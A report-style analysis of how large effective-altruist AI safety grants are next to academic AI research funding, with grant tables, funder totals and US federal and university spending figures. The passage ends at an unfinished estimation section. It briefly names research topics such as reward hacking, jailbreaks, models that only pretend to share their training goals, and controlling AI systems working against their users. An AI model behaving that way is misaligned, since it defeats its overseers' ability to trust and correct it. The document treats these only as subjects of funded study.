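# How Large Effective-Altruist AI Safety Grants Are Relative to Academic AI Research Funding

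## The charge that safety grants redirected academic AI research

Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement whose members use evidence and calculation to try to find where donations do the most good. Its early donors paid mostly for things like malaria nets and deworming pills, but since about 2015 some of its richest backers have also funded AI safety research, which aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm, including human extinction. Part of that money goes to universities. Critics say it has shifted academic AI research towards catastrophic risks and away from the harms AI already does. Defenders usually answer that the sums are too small to have shifted it much.

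### The funders

Most effective-altruist money for AI safety comes from Open Philanthropy, which was set up by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, date its AI risk programme to 2016 and put its grants for the field at $330 million by 2023. A narrow list of effective-altruist funders also includes the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations and makes mostly small grants; the FTX Future Fund, which gave away Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency money until his exchange collapsed in November 2022; and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors.

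A wide list includes funders whose ties to the movement are looser or more disputed. These include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gives; the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit to which Elon Musk gave $10 million in start-up funding in 2015; and Macroscopic, a smaller grantmaker. The choice of list can change a total by hundreds of millions of dollars.

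### The charge

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google after a dispute over a paper on the problems of large language models, made the best-known version of the charge in WIRED in 2022. Her case has two premises, that research priorities follow funding and that the sums here are large. She was criticizing more than university grants. We Count's catalogue entry for the essay, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*, describes it as an analysis of the movement's effect on the AI research agenda and of a resulting race to build harmful systems. DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, has continued this line of inquiry. Its web page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, named after an acronym for a cluster of futurist ideologies, examines how artificial general intelligence became a dominant goal in AI and mentions big technology companies' money as well as ideology.

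Gebru's first premise, that funding steers research, has support from people outside the dispute. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews around the movement, most of them from 2016 to 2021. In one, a computer science professor said that switching to AI safety would mean losing funding and supporting fewer students. This fits Gebru's premise, but the usual sources of research money were steering the professor away from safety, an effect her side seldom mentions. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes a similar effect within the field, where past grants favoured technical work on alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend) over research on human beings. But the two grant programmes it names as examples belong to OpenAI and the UK government's AI Security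 Institute. Since funders of every kind seem to steer research, the charge against effective altruists has to rest on how much they gave and where.

Critics mostly take the amount from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher. In Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, published that December, Weiss-Blatt wrote that effective-altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars into an "AI Existential Risk" ecosystem since 2014. The figure came from the funders' own websites and public donation databases. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, and the rest came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the FTX Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. Weiss-Blatt left out spending on nearer concerns such as fairness, privacy, disinformation and jobs, so the figure is a fairly clean count of money for catastrophic risk. However, it covers the whole ecosystem, and universities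 are only one part of that.

A year later, Techdirt's *2024: AI Panic Flooded The Zone* put the total at $1.6 billion, triple the earlier figure. Most of the increase came from a gift of cryptocurrency that the Future of Life Institute had converted into $665 million. Because this is money that one organisation received, it is weak evidence of how much reached any researcher. If the Institute later grants some of it to another group in the ecosystem, a careless count will include the same dollars twice.

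As the charge spread, the funding figures were no longer tied to what they had measured. Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), a syndicated Washington Post story, had already reported that Open Philanthropy alone spent nearly half a billion dollars on a pipeline of talent. That figure resembles Weiss-Blatt's but covers different donors and a different purpose. By November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, was citing Weiss-Blatt's research in an attack on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, put the sum by then at more than $1 billion. Sacks was still blaming that complex for consumers' dislike of AI when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) covered the dispute in April. Sacks's version of the charge is that the money buys public opinion, and it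 largely leaves out university research.

Taillandier and colleagues revive the charge. They conclude that effective altruists ultimately want to remake academic fields from within, and they use AI safety and computer science as their case. Their evidence for the ambition is good. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, wrote that no mainstream academic field could count as the home of expertise on risks from advanced AI. A funder who believes that has an obvious reason to build such a field. The study's interviews can't show whether the funder succeeded, because they cover how effective altruists choose and justify their causes.

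The charge could hold even if effective altruists paid for only a small share of AI research. Most research money is already committed to existing laboratories, problems and staff, so a donor who pays for new questions in a field with few other funders may decide which questions get asked at all. The students on those grants become the next supervisors and reviewers. On this version of the charge, a modest sum given early and steadily to a small field could change research in ways that a much larger sum spread over all of computer science could not. Campos and Schiff, who are broadly sympathetic to these donors, come close to agreeing when they say it is "difficult to overstate" how important Open Philanthropy's sustained giving was for the field's growth.

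### The reply

Defenders of the grants say they are tiny beside what governments and companies spend on AI, and rough comparisons make this plausible even without government figures. Campos and Schiff note that the vast majority of AI research and development takes place in companies. Universities also receive far larger gifts from donors with no particular interest in AI catastrophe. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race*, Stephen Schwarzman, the head of the investment firm Blackstone, gave MIT $350 million in 2018 for a college of computing. That gift exceeds everything Open Philanthropy had granted for AI risk, by Campos and Schiff's count for 2023. AI ethics has rich funders too. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) found that 58% of the AI ethics faculty it studied looked to big technology companies for money.

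A second part of the reply is that some of the half billion went to recipients other than universities. Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, about an eleventh of the $330 million. By Weiss-Blatt's own figures, it also gave roughly $11.8 million to two YouTube channels, Kurzgesagt and Rational Animations. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which featured heavily in the 2023 press coverage, started with a little over $1.5 million. The wide list also includes $500,000 that the Future of Life Institute paid the Center for Humane Technology for policy work and messaging, as Weiss-Blatt (2026) reports in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*. These cases are hand-picked, so they don't establish how much universities received, but they do show that the headline total is too high an estimate of that amount.

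Factors other than grants may also have drawn academics to AI safety. Campos and Schiff credit empirical research at OpenAI with doing much to bring the field into mainstream academia. After that came the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the resignation from Google of Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most famous AI researchers, and a public statement on extinction risk signed by hundreds of professors. A professor who took up safety in 2023 may have been responding to this news rather than to grants. However, these events may not have been independent of the grants.

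Open Philanthropy had funded OpenAI, and according to Weiss-Blatt, it provided over 90% of the funding for the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the extinction statement.

The OpenAI grant also shows how hard it is to test whether a grant redirected research. Campos and Schiff describe an argument among safety donors over whether that $30 million sped up AI progress. Some said it clearly had. Others said OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, so the grant changed little except the donor's influence over the company. The same doubt applies to university grants, since even a large one redirects nobody if the professor would have studied the topic anyway on a government award.

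### Two questions

Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides comparing safety grants with different totals. Defenders use all funding for AI research, at universities or sometimes everywhere, and ask whether the grants could have redirected the whole field. Careful critics use the funding for particular subfields such as alignment, where the grants look much larger. Campos and Schiff mention branches of safety research with no more than a few dozen people. A grant that would be negligible in a large computer science department's budget could pay for a good part of such a branch.

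Both sides can therefore be right. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who describe a close-knit safety community with an outsized influence on policy. But that influence is not evidence that computer scientists in general changed what they study, so critics need a further argument to extend their claim from the safety subfield to AI research as a whole. Likewise, defenders can't answer a complaint about alignment research just by citing the size of the whole federal budget.

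### Safety research and ethics research

Any count of safety grants needs a boundary around safety. Campos and Schiff define the field by its aim, which is to keep AI systems in line with human goals and to prevent them from posing an unacceptable threat to humanity. Its researchers put most weight on severe to catastrophic risks, and much of their work is technical. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the research agenda to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set out five problems:

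- preventing harmful side effects while a system pursues its goal;
- preventing reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted;
- supervising systems whose work people cannot check in full;
- letting a system explore without doing damage;
- keeping a system reliable when conditions differ from those of its training.

AI ethics research grew out of computing ethics, philosophy, law, sociology and several other disciplines. Its main subjects are bias and discrimination, transparency, accountability, and who holds power over AI systems. Campos and Schiff stress that the AI ethics and AI safety communities overlap, for example on privacy, manipulation and job losses, and that any short description of them oversimplifies. They also report that competition for attention and funding has caused resentment between the two, which helps explain why the argument about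 grant sizes gets heated.

The overlap makes it hard to calculate what share of safety research effective-altruist funders paid for. A hospital research group that wants its scan-reading software to work on a new scanner is studying the last of the five problems, quite possibly without considering human extinction, so its work is safety research by topic but not by purpose. This report defines safety grants by purpose, as money for research, policy work or training meant to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, while records of university research are mostly organized by topic. Effective-altruist funders paid for a small part of the subfield if it includes all work on reliability and on explaining models' decisions. Their share looks much larger if the subfield includes only work on catastrophic risk, since few other funders set out to pay for that.

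### The funding share

The quantity that both sides need is a fraction:

**Funding share = safety grants to universities in a year ÷ all research money in the same field, place and year**

"All research money" includes the safety grants themselves, so the share cannot exceed 100%. Five things have to match above and below the line.

The grants and the research budget they are compared with must cover the same period, which is the easiest thing to get wrong. Weiss-Blatt's half billion covers about ten years, or roughly $50 million a year on average, so dividing the full sum by one year's research budget inflates the share about tenfold. The two figures must also cover the same countries, because these funders give to Oxford as well as Berkeley, while national statistics cover only one country. The budget must be for the field that the claim is about, whether that is all AI research or alignment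 alone. If it covers only universities, grants to companies, campaign groups and video channels must be excluded.

Lastly, a funder usually announces the full sum it has committed to a grant, which may run for several years, while universities report what they spent in one fiscal year.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a country's universities spend $1 billion on AI research in a year, including $20 million on AI safety, and a foundation announces $60 million for AI safety. Non-profits receive $20 million, universities abroad receive $10 million, and the country's own universities receive the remaining $30 million, which they spend evenly over three years.

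| Comparison | Careless version | Matched version |
|---|---|---|
| All academic AI research | $60 million ÷ $1 billion = 6% | $10 million ÷ $1 billion = 1% |
| Academic AI safety research | $60 million ÷ $20 million = 300% | $10 million ÷ $20 million = 50% |

Somebody would probably catch the 300% figure because it is impossible. The 6% figure looks reasonable but is six times too high. The two matched figures are both correct, but a defender of the grants would quote the 1% and a critic would quote the 50%.

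## What effective-altruist funders give, and how much reaches universities

Effective-altruist funders gave a few million dollars a year to AI safety in the mid-2010s and expect to give more than a billion in 2026. Little of the recent growth has visibly gone to universities. Known grants suggest that universities receive between $6 million and $26 million a year, not counting a large policy centre at Georgetown University. The biggest new grants go to independent research organisations.

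### Yearly totals

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a history of the field compiled from a table of grants, papers and other events, puts Open Philanthropy's grants for technical safety research at $1.19 million in 2015 and $81.7 million at their peak in 2021. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, published its own totals for recent years in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). These cover technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and setting up organisations to work on the subject).

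| Year | Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.19 million | Technical safety research |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | Technical safety research |
| 2017 | $43.2 million | Technical safety research |
| 2021 | $81.7 million | Technical safety research |
| 2024 | $168 million | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| 2025 | $351 million | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
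| 2026 | Over $1 billion (expected) | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |

Growth between 2021 and 2024 looks larger than it was because the coverage changed. For 2024, the *Genealogy* counts only about $28 million of technical safety grants, a sixth of the funder's broader total. The last three rows have the same coverage, and they show giving more than doubling in one year and nearly tripling in the next. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. All three rows show commitments, not a single year's spending.

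A single grant can also distort a year's total. Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants in 2017 included the $30 million for OpenAI, and without it they would have come to about $13 million.

Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026), so the $351 million for AI safety was at most about a third of its giving.

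The other funders are much smaller. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, collects their figures from grant lists, job advertisements and private communications. Manifund is itself a small funder and runs a website where donors choose projects to support. In the table below, Coefficient Giving's row comes from its own statement and the other rows come from the bulletin.

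| Funder | List | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Narrow | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Narrow | $60 million | $200 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund, now the Transformative AI Fund | Narrow | $1.2 million | $4 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Wide | $35 million | $64 million |
| Macroscopic | Wide | $30 million | Up to $100 million |
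| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Wide | About $15 million | $40 million |
| Future of Life Institute | Wide | $7.1 million | No figure |
| Manifund | Wide | $6 million | $8 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Wide | No figure | $100 million |
| Lightcone Commons | Wide | Not yet operating | $45 million |

The narrow list adds up to about $412 million for 2025 and $1.2 billion for 2026. The wide list adds up to about $505 million for 2025 and nearly $1.6 billion for 2026. Some of the 2026 figures are uncertain. Longview's $200 million, for example, was a target in hiring materials that it has since taken down.

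The wide totals may also count some money twice, such as the roughly $2 million that the Long-Term Future Fund put into Lightcone Commons, a new system in which several donors share a panel of evaluators. Not all of the money goes to AI, either. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recipients by subject and found that 86% of that year's money, or roughly $30 million, went to AI.

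The narrow and wide lists have become harder to separate. Jaan Tallinn used to be the Survival and Flourishing Fund's only main donor, but in 2026 Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, joined him. Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the $63 million in that year's main round, and Tallinn supplied $34 million. Tallinn's contribution was about as much as the fund gave in all of 2025, so nearly all of the fund's growth came from Moskovitz.

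In earlier years the Long-Term Future Fund gave $5 million to $6 million a year across AI and other causes. The FTX Future Fund gave $18.7 million to named AI safety recipients between February and August 2022, or about $32 million by the broader estimate in the *Genealogy*.

### From a list of grants to a yearly figure

None of these totals separates universities from other recipients, so the amount universities receive has to be calculated from individual grants. Open Philanthropy published an entry for most of its grants, giving the recipient, purpose, amount and often the number of years. Many of the same entries appear on the websites of Good Ventures, the foundation through which Tuna and Moskovitz pay for most of the grants, and Longterm Wiki, a reference site. The calculation includes only grants to universities, sorts them by what they pay for, and divides each amount by the number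 of years it covers.

A convenient sample is a run of 25 grants from about early 2025 in Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* category. Seven went to universities: two each to Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin, and one each to Oxford, MIT and the University of Illinois. Those seven total about $13.0 million of the $29.6 million granted, or 44%.

A few recipients are hard to classify. The Centre for the Governance of AI began at Oxford but is now an independent non-profit, so its two grants are not counted as university funding. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative is also a non-profit, but its $59,400 was for the InterACT Lab at UC Berkeley, which received another $775,000 directly. Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, is listed under his own name with $680,000 for research on benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI systems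 can do. Counting Kang's $680,000 and the $59,400 as university funding would raise the universities' share to only 47%.

Sorting the seven grants by subject makes a larger difference. The largest, $5.4 million to Oxford, is for AI governance. MIT's $3.6 million is for studying trends in AI and its effects on society, which is closer to economics than to computer science. A $100,000 grant to Berkeley paid for a training course in red-teaming, where people attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. The remaining $3.9 million, about 30% of the university money, went to technical research. That smaller amount is the relevant one for judging whether these grants could have redirected computer science departments.

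A single grant can fit more than one category. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025) describes a technical programme within a policy centre, with support for postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty. This report counts the grant as policy because its stated aim is analysis that helps govern AI.

The last step is to spread each grant over its term. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* (2025) records $2,587,634 over three years, or about $863,000 a year, for Jacob Steinhardt's lab to buy computing power. The award dates from May 2025, so only about seven months of it, or $503,000, belongs in 2025. Counting the whole grant in 2025 would overstate that year's funding fivefold.

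The University of Texas at Austin has two such grants. Good Ventures lists $885,000 over two years for safety research and fieldbuilding under Christian Tarsney and Brad Knox, which Longterm Wiki's *University of Texas at Austin — AI Safety Research* dates to December 2024. Longterm Wiki's *The University of Texas at Austin — Research on AI Safety* lists another $1,650,000 over three years for Scott Aaronson, a theorist who studies the limits of efficient computation, to work on questions connecting his field with AI safety.

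The same division has a much larger effect on Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre in Washington. CSET opened in 2019 with $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*.

| Grant | Category | Commitment | Term | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgetown, CSET (2019) | Policy | $55,000,000 | 5 years | $11,000,000 |
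| Oxford, AI Governance Initiative (2025) | Policy | $5,423,018 | 4 years | $1,355,755 |
| Berkeley, Steinhardt (2025) | Technical | $2,587,634 | 3 years | $862,545 |
| Texas, Aaronson (2025) | Technical | $1,650,000 | 3 years | $550,000 |
| Texas, Tarsney and Knox (2024) | Technical, with some fieldbuilding | $885,000 | 2 years | $442,500 |

We assume that each grant is spent evenly over its term. But a lab may buy most of its computing power at the start, and a new centre usually spends little until it has hired staff. Uneven spending can make the figure for a single year too high or too low, though the errors cancel out over the full term.

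Totals should be given both with and without CSET, because at $11 million a year it received more than three times as much as the other four grants in the table combined. CSET is a university centre, so it belongs in a count of money reaching universities. But it studies security policy and trains few machine learning researchers, so including it in a comparison with computer science budgets would greatly overstate the funder's reach in that field.

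### University grants since 2016

Universities received a large share of the early money. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $5.6 million to Berkeley's new Center for Human-Compatible AI, led by Stuart Russell. The *Genealogy* counts $6.56 million for technical safety that year. If that total includes the grant, as it should, the centre received about 85% of it.

The *Genealogy* gives the grant's term as two years, which would make it $2.8 million a year. If the money was meant to last five years, the annual figure would be $1.1 million. Mistaking the term of a single early grant could more than double the estimate for a year with few other grants.

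Smaller grants to individual professors followed. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* records $1,111,000 over three years for Steinhardt, mostly to support students working on robustness (keeping AI systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions), how machines can learn human values, and related problems. That is about $370,000 a year, less than half the annual value of the computing grant Steinhardt's lab received in 2025.

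In April 2022, Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* announced a broader set of grants, totaling $14,459,002, for work on modern neural networks. The topics included measuring and forecasting risks, improving the human feedback used to train AI systems, and making those systems truthful. Of the 24 recipients it names, 19 were at universities or similar institutions, including Cornell, New York University, Stanford, Princeton, Toronto and Columbia. Of the other five, Peter Clark was at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research laboratory, and four were listed without an institution.

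Open Philanthropy did not disclose how much each recipient received. If all recipients had received the same amount, the universities' share would be about $11.4 million, or $600,000 for each professor. The true figure could differ, especially if professors with several students received more than people working alone. At least one recipient, David Bau at Northeastern University, who studies what happens inside language models, received another $562,128 over two years that November to continue his project.

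In March 2022 Open Philanthropy gave MIT $13.3 million for research on AI trends and impacts, the same line of work that received the $3.6 million in 2025. The April round supported many professors working on technical alignment, but its total was only slightly larger. The two areas therefore received nearly equal amounts of university grant money in 2022, although technical alignment had far more recipients.

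Most other university grants are small. Open Philanthropy gave Cornell $342,645 for Lionel Levine's alignment research and Yale $596,200 over two years to test how persuasive language models are. It also gave $133,402 to the University of California, Santa Barbara, and $74,132 to the University of Minnesota for tests of how well language models automate legal work. Open Philanthropy's *University of Toronto — Alignment Research* lists $80,000 for Toryn Klassen and a separate $520,000 grant to Toronto over four years. Open Philanthropy gave Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government $264,666 over two years for a project on protecting advanced AI systems from cyber theft.

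Princeton received a larger sum, $863,143, for a project under Arvind Narayanan to benchmark how well AI can do AI research, according to Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University — AI R&D Benchmark*. Narayanan is a well-known sceptic of predictions of AI catastrophe, so at least some of this money went to academics who do not share the funder's outlook.

These eight smaller grants, from Cornell's to Princeton's, total about $2.9 million. Even if they had all run at the same time, they would have added only about $1.3 million a year. Missing a grant of this size therefore makes little difference to a national comparison.

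Training grants are smaller still. Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)* (2025) describes two grants totalling $380,800 for a summer research fellowship for undergraduate and graduate students. The university received $244,728, and the rest went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the non-profit that also supports the InterACT Lab. A search for university recipients would therefore miss more than a third of the money.

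The largest recent opportunity for academics was Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals, *A Call for AI Safety Research*. Open Philanthropy said it expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months and could spend substantially more if the applications were good enough. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. The call covered 21 research areas, including "jailbreaks" that get a model to do what its developers tried to prevent, models that only pretend to share the goals of their training, and ways to monitor a model's internal workings.

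Academics could apply for research costs or for a project lasting six months to two years. New professors and people seeking faculty jobs could ask for a start-up package to open a laboratory. But independent non-profits could also apply, for general support and for money to start new organisations. The academic share of the awards does not appear to be public. Steinhardt's and Aaronson's 2025 grants came a month after applications closed, so they may be among them. If so, together they make up about a tenth of the planned $40 million.

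### A yearly range

The published records do not allow a full count of university grants. The funder's main AI fund lists 189 grants for 2025, and a count would require finding the recipient and term of each, then adding the grants missing from the list. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* (2025), a compilation of the movement's grant records, suggested that Open Philanthropy's database was missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks.

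*Announcing Trace* describes Manifund's Trace database, which is wider, as tracking $2.8 billion of AI safety funding in more than 4,500 grants since 2003, from funders of every kind. However, Trace fills gaps with rough estimates, and it itemises only 9% of the money it counts for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Estimated lump sums can improve the field-wide total, but they don't show which recipients were universities.

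Adding up the yearly value of every identified university grant running on a given date can still give a useful range. Several large grants have no published term. University grants with a known term mostly run for two to four years, so the low case for 2022 assumes four years for grants without one, and the high case assumes two. The low case also counts $11.4 million of the April 2022 round as going to universities, and the high case counts the whole round.

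| University grants running in June 2022 | Low case, per year | High case, per year |
|---|---|---|
| MIT, AI trends and impacts | $3.3 million | $6.6 million |
| April 2022 alignment round | $2.9 million | $7.2 million |
| Berkeley, Steinhardt's 2019 grant | $0.4 million | $0.4 million |
| **Total without CSET** | **$6.6 million** | **$14.2 million** |
| Georgetown, CSET | $11.0 million | $11.0 million |
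| **Total with CSET** | **$17.6 million** | **$25.2 million** |

For June 2025, the four grants with known terms in the earlier table, excluding CSET, come to $3.2 million a year. Berkeley's training course and the Chicago fellowship add about $0.3 million. The other identified grants are $3.6 million to MIT, $775,000 to Berkeley's InterACT Lab, and $615,000 to a University of Illinois project on auditing AI systems without revealing their secrets. Spread over two years, these three would add $2.5 million a year, bringing the total to about $6 million.

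Longer terms would lower the yearly value of those three grants but raise the total. If MIT's 2022 grant and the April 2022 awards also ran for four years, they would still have been paying out in June 2025, and the total would be $11 million to $12 million.

The 2025 call is the largest unknown. If universities had won all $40 million and spent it over two years, their annual total would have risen by $20 million to about $26 million. They almost certainly won less, since the call was also open to independent organisations. The $26 million may also include Steinhardt's and Aaronson's grants twice. However, Open Philanthropy kept the option of spending more than $40 million.

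So a reasonable range without CSET is $7 million to $14 million a year in 2022 and $6 million to $26 million in 2025. The 2025 range allows for many missing grants. If the database showed only half of the grants, doubling the $6 million to $12 million from identified grants would give $12 million to $24 million.

Including CSET makes the largest difference between 2019 and 2023, when its founding grant was worth $11 million a year. That grant would have run out by about the start of 2024, so only a renewal would add to the 2025 range. For 2020, the grants with known terms total only $0.4 million without CSET and $11.4 million with it. The low figure is certainly incomplete, but a critic and a defender could still quote figures for that year that differ almost thirtyfold.

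These ranges cover only Open Philanthropy. The other funders probably add a modest amount. The Long-Term Future Fund's recorded grants for 2025 totalled $1.2 million across all types of recipient. The Future of Life Institute gave $5.25 million of its $7.1 million to a risk management centre, an international association and the media company HITRECORD, none of which is a university. That left about $1.8 million for all other recipients. The Institute also ran a fellowship for PhD students, which it has paused. Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have larger budgets and could raise the university figure by more, but neither publishes a total for universities.

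### Where the recent growth went

Known university grants grew little, if at all, between 2022 and 2025, while the funder's total for AI safety more than doubled between 2024 and 2025 alone. The largest new grants help explain the difference. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* records $28,675,000 over three years, from September 2025, for an independent non-profit to expand its research team and start a fellowship programme. That grant is nearly as large as all 25 grants in the early 2025 sample combined. At $9.6 million a year, it exceeds the $6 million estimate for identified university grants in June 2025.

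Another $25.6 million over three years went to BlueDot Impact, an independent organisation that runs training courses. The 44% university share in the early 2025 sample cannot be applied to the whole year, because a handful of later grants to non-profits would have cut it sharply.

The grants that Coefficient Giving singled out in September 2026 are larger still.

| Recipient | Commitment | Term | Is it a university? |
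|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | No term given | No, a new alignment research organisation |
| Redwood Research | Over $70 million | 2 years | No, an independent research laboratory |
| Epoch AI | $68 million | 3 years | No, an independent organisation that tracks AI progress |
| Jacob Tsimerman's institute | $10 million | No term given | A new institute, with no host university named |

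Coefficient Giving's largest ever AI safety grant went to Resolution, which Geoffrey Irving leads. Resolution has absorbed Timaeus, a small research non-profit that began with $143,000 in 2023, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). Redwood is known for its research on controlling AI systems that may be working against their users. Redwood's grant, spread over two years, is worth at least $35 million a year, more than the high estimate for all university grants in 2025. Epoch's comes to nearly $23 million a year.

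Tsimerman's institute is the only borderline case. Tsimerman is a mathematician who has won the Fields Medal, and the institute will encourage leading mathematicians, many of whom presumably will hold university posts, to work on AI safety. Even if the whole $10 million counted as academic funding, it would be only about 3% of the four grants combined.

Those four make up roughly 30% of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. The other 70% could include large university grants, but based on the funder's plans, most of it seems likely to go to organisations. Coefficient Giving has made most of its grants above $20 million for catastrophic risks this year, and it says staff time is the main limit on its work. A few very large grants take less staff time than hundreds of small ones, and an ordinary professor's laboratory would struggle to spend $20 million. Through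 its new programme, Project Tailwind, the funder is also looking for people to found safety organisations and offers them from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

The public grants list overstates universities' share of this growth. By November 2026, the funder's main AI fund had listed 75 grants for the year, worth $240.6 million. According to Manifund, the database was missing the grants to Resolution, Redwood and Tsimerman's institute, which total about $240 million. Including them would roughly halve any university share calculated from the list.

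## Federal and university money for academic AI research

US universities spent an estimated $1.4 billion to $3.1 billion on AI research in fiscal 2024, and most of that was federal money. The low figure covers only AI within computing research, and the high figure adds AI in medicine, engineering and other fields. The government publishes separate figures for AI research and university research, but none for university AI research alone.

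The figures on AI research come from the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme (NITRD), through which federal agencies coordinate their work on computing. They show what each agency spends on AI research wherever it takes place, including at companies, national laboratories and the agencies' own laboratories. The figures on university research come from the Higher Education Research and Development (HERD) Survey, a yearly census of US universities. It covers money from every source and sorts it by academic field, but AI is not one of the fields.

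### Federal spending on AI research

The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) puts federal spending on AI research at about $3.91 billion in 2024 and $4.19 billion in 2025, with $2.82 billion proposed for 2026. Its table groups the agencies by department, except for the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine.

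| Funder | 2024 (actual) | 2025 (estimated) | 2026 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | $1,270 million | $1,265 million | $748 million |
| NSF | $825 million | $890 million | $517 million |
| Department of Defense | $806 million | $855 million | $636 million |
| Department of Energy | $468 million | $646 million | $531 million |
| All others | $543 million | $536 million | $391 million |
| **Total** | **$3,911 million** | **$4,191 million** | **$2,823 million** |

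Some columns are a million dollars off because of rounding.

Each total combines spending on core AI and cross-cutting AI. Core AI is research mainly about AI, which received $2.24 billion in 2024. Cross-cutting AI is the AI portion of research mainly about something else, such as robotics, cybersecurity or managing large datasets, and it received $1.67 billion. Agencies report the full cost of a robotics programme under robotics and list its AI portion separately as cross-cutting AI, so adding core and cross-cutting AI does not count any spending twice.

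Defense led in core AI funding in 2024 with $682 million, followed by NSF with $550 million, Energy with $352 million and NIH with $290 million. NIH ranks first when cross-cutting AI is included, because it reported another $980 million in that category, more than half of it in large-scale data management. Much of that money presumably pays medical researchers to analyse data with machine learning. The NITRD figures count their work as AI research, but few of them would have been candidates to work on AI alignment, whatever a donor offered.

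The figures for the three years are not equally reliable. The 2024 column shows agencies' final budgets, the 2025 column estimates them from what Congress approved, and the 2026 column shows what the President requested in May 2025. By the time the supplement came out a year later, Congress had passed a very different budget for NSF. Actual federal spending on AI research in 2026 is therefore probably higher than the $2.82 billion requested.

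### University spending on computing research

Universities spent $3.96 billion on computing research in fiscal 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population*. The Center is the NSF office that runs the HERD Survey. A companion table, *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures*, breaks down the federally funded portion by agency.

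| Source of money for university computing research | Fiscal 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | $2,597 million | 66% |
| – Department of Defense | $1,151 million | 29% |
| – NSF | $910 million | 23% |
| – Department of Health and Human Services, including NIH | $214 million | 5% |
| – Other federal agencies | $322 million | 8% |
| Universities' own funds | $857 million | 22% |
| State and local government | $96 million | 2% |
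| Companies, non-profits and all others | $406 million | 10% |
| **Total** | **$3,956 million** | **100%** |

Universities spent $117.6 billion on research in all fields between July 2023 and June 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024* (2026). Computing made up little more than 3% of that total, and life sciences made up 57%. Spending on computing research had grown 9.4% from $3.62 billion the year before.

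The Defense Department is the largest source, ahead of NSF. Some of its money probably pays for work unlike that of a professor's laboratory, because the survey counts Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory as part of the university. That laboratory spent $2.55 billion on research across all fields in fiscal 2024, well over half of the university's total.

Universities contributed $857 million of their own money, nearly as much as NSF. The survey includes only money that a university tracks separately as research spending, so it excludes professors' ordinary teaching salaries. Some of the universities' money supplements outside grants, so it goes to topics the outside funders chose. Departments can use the rest to support work that no outside funder has chosen, which makes it harder for any single donor to steer a whole department.

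### Estimating the total

Estimating total funding for academic AI research requires assuming either what share of the federal AI money in the NITRD figures reaches universities or what share of the computing research in the HERD Survey is about AI.

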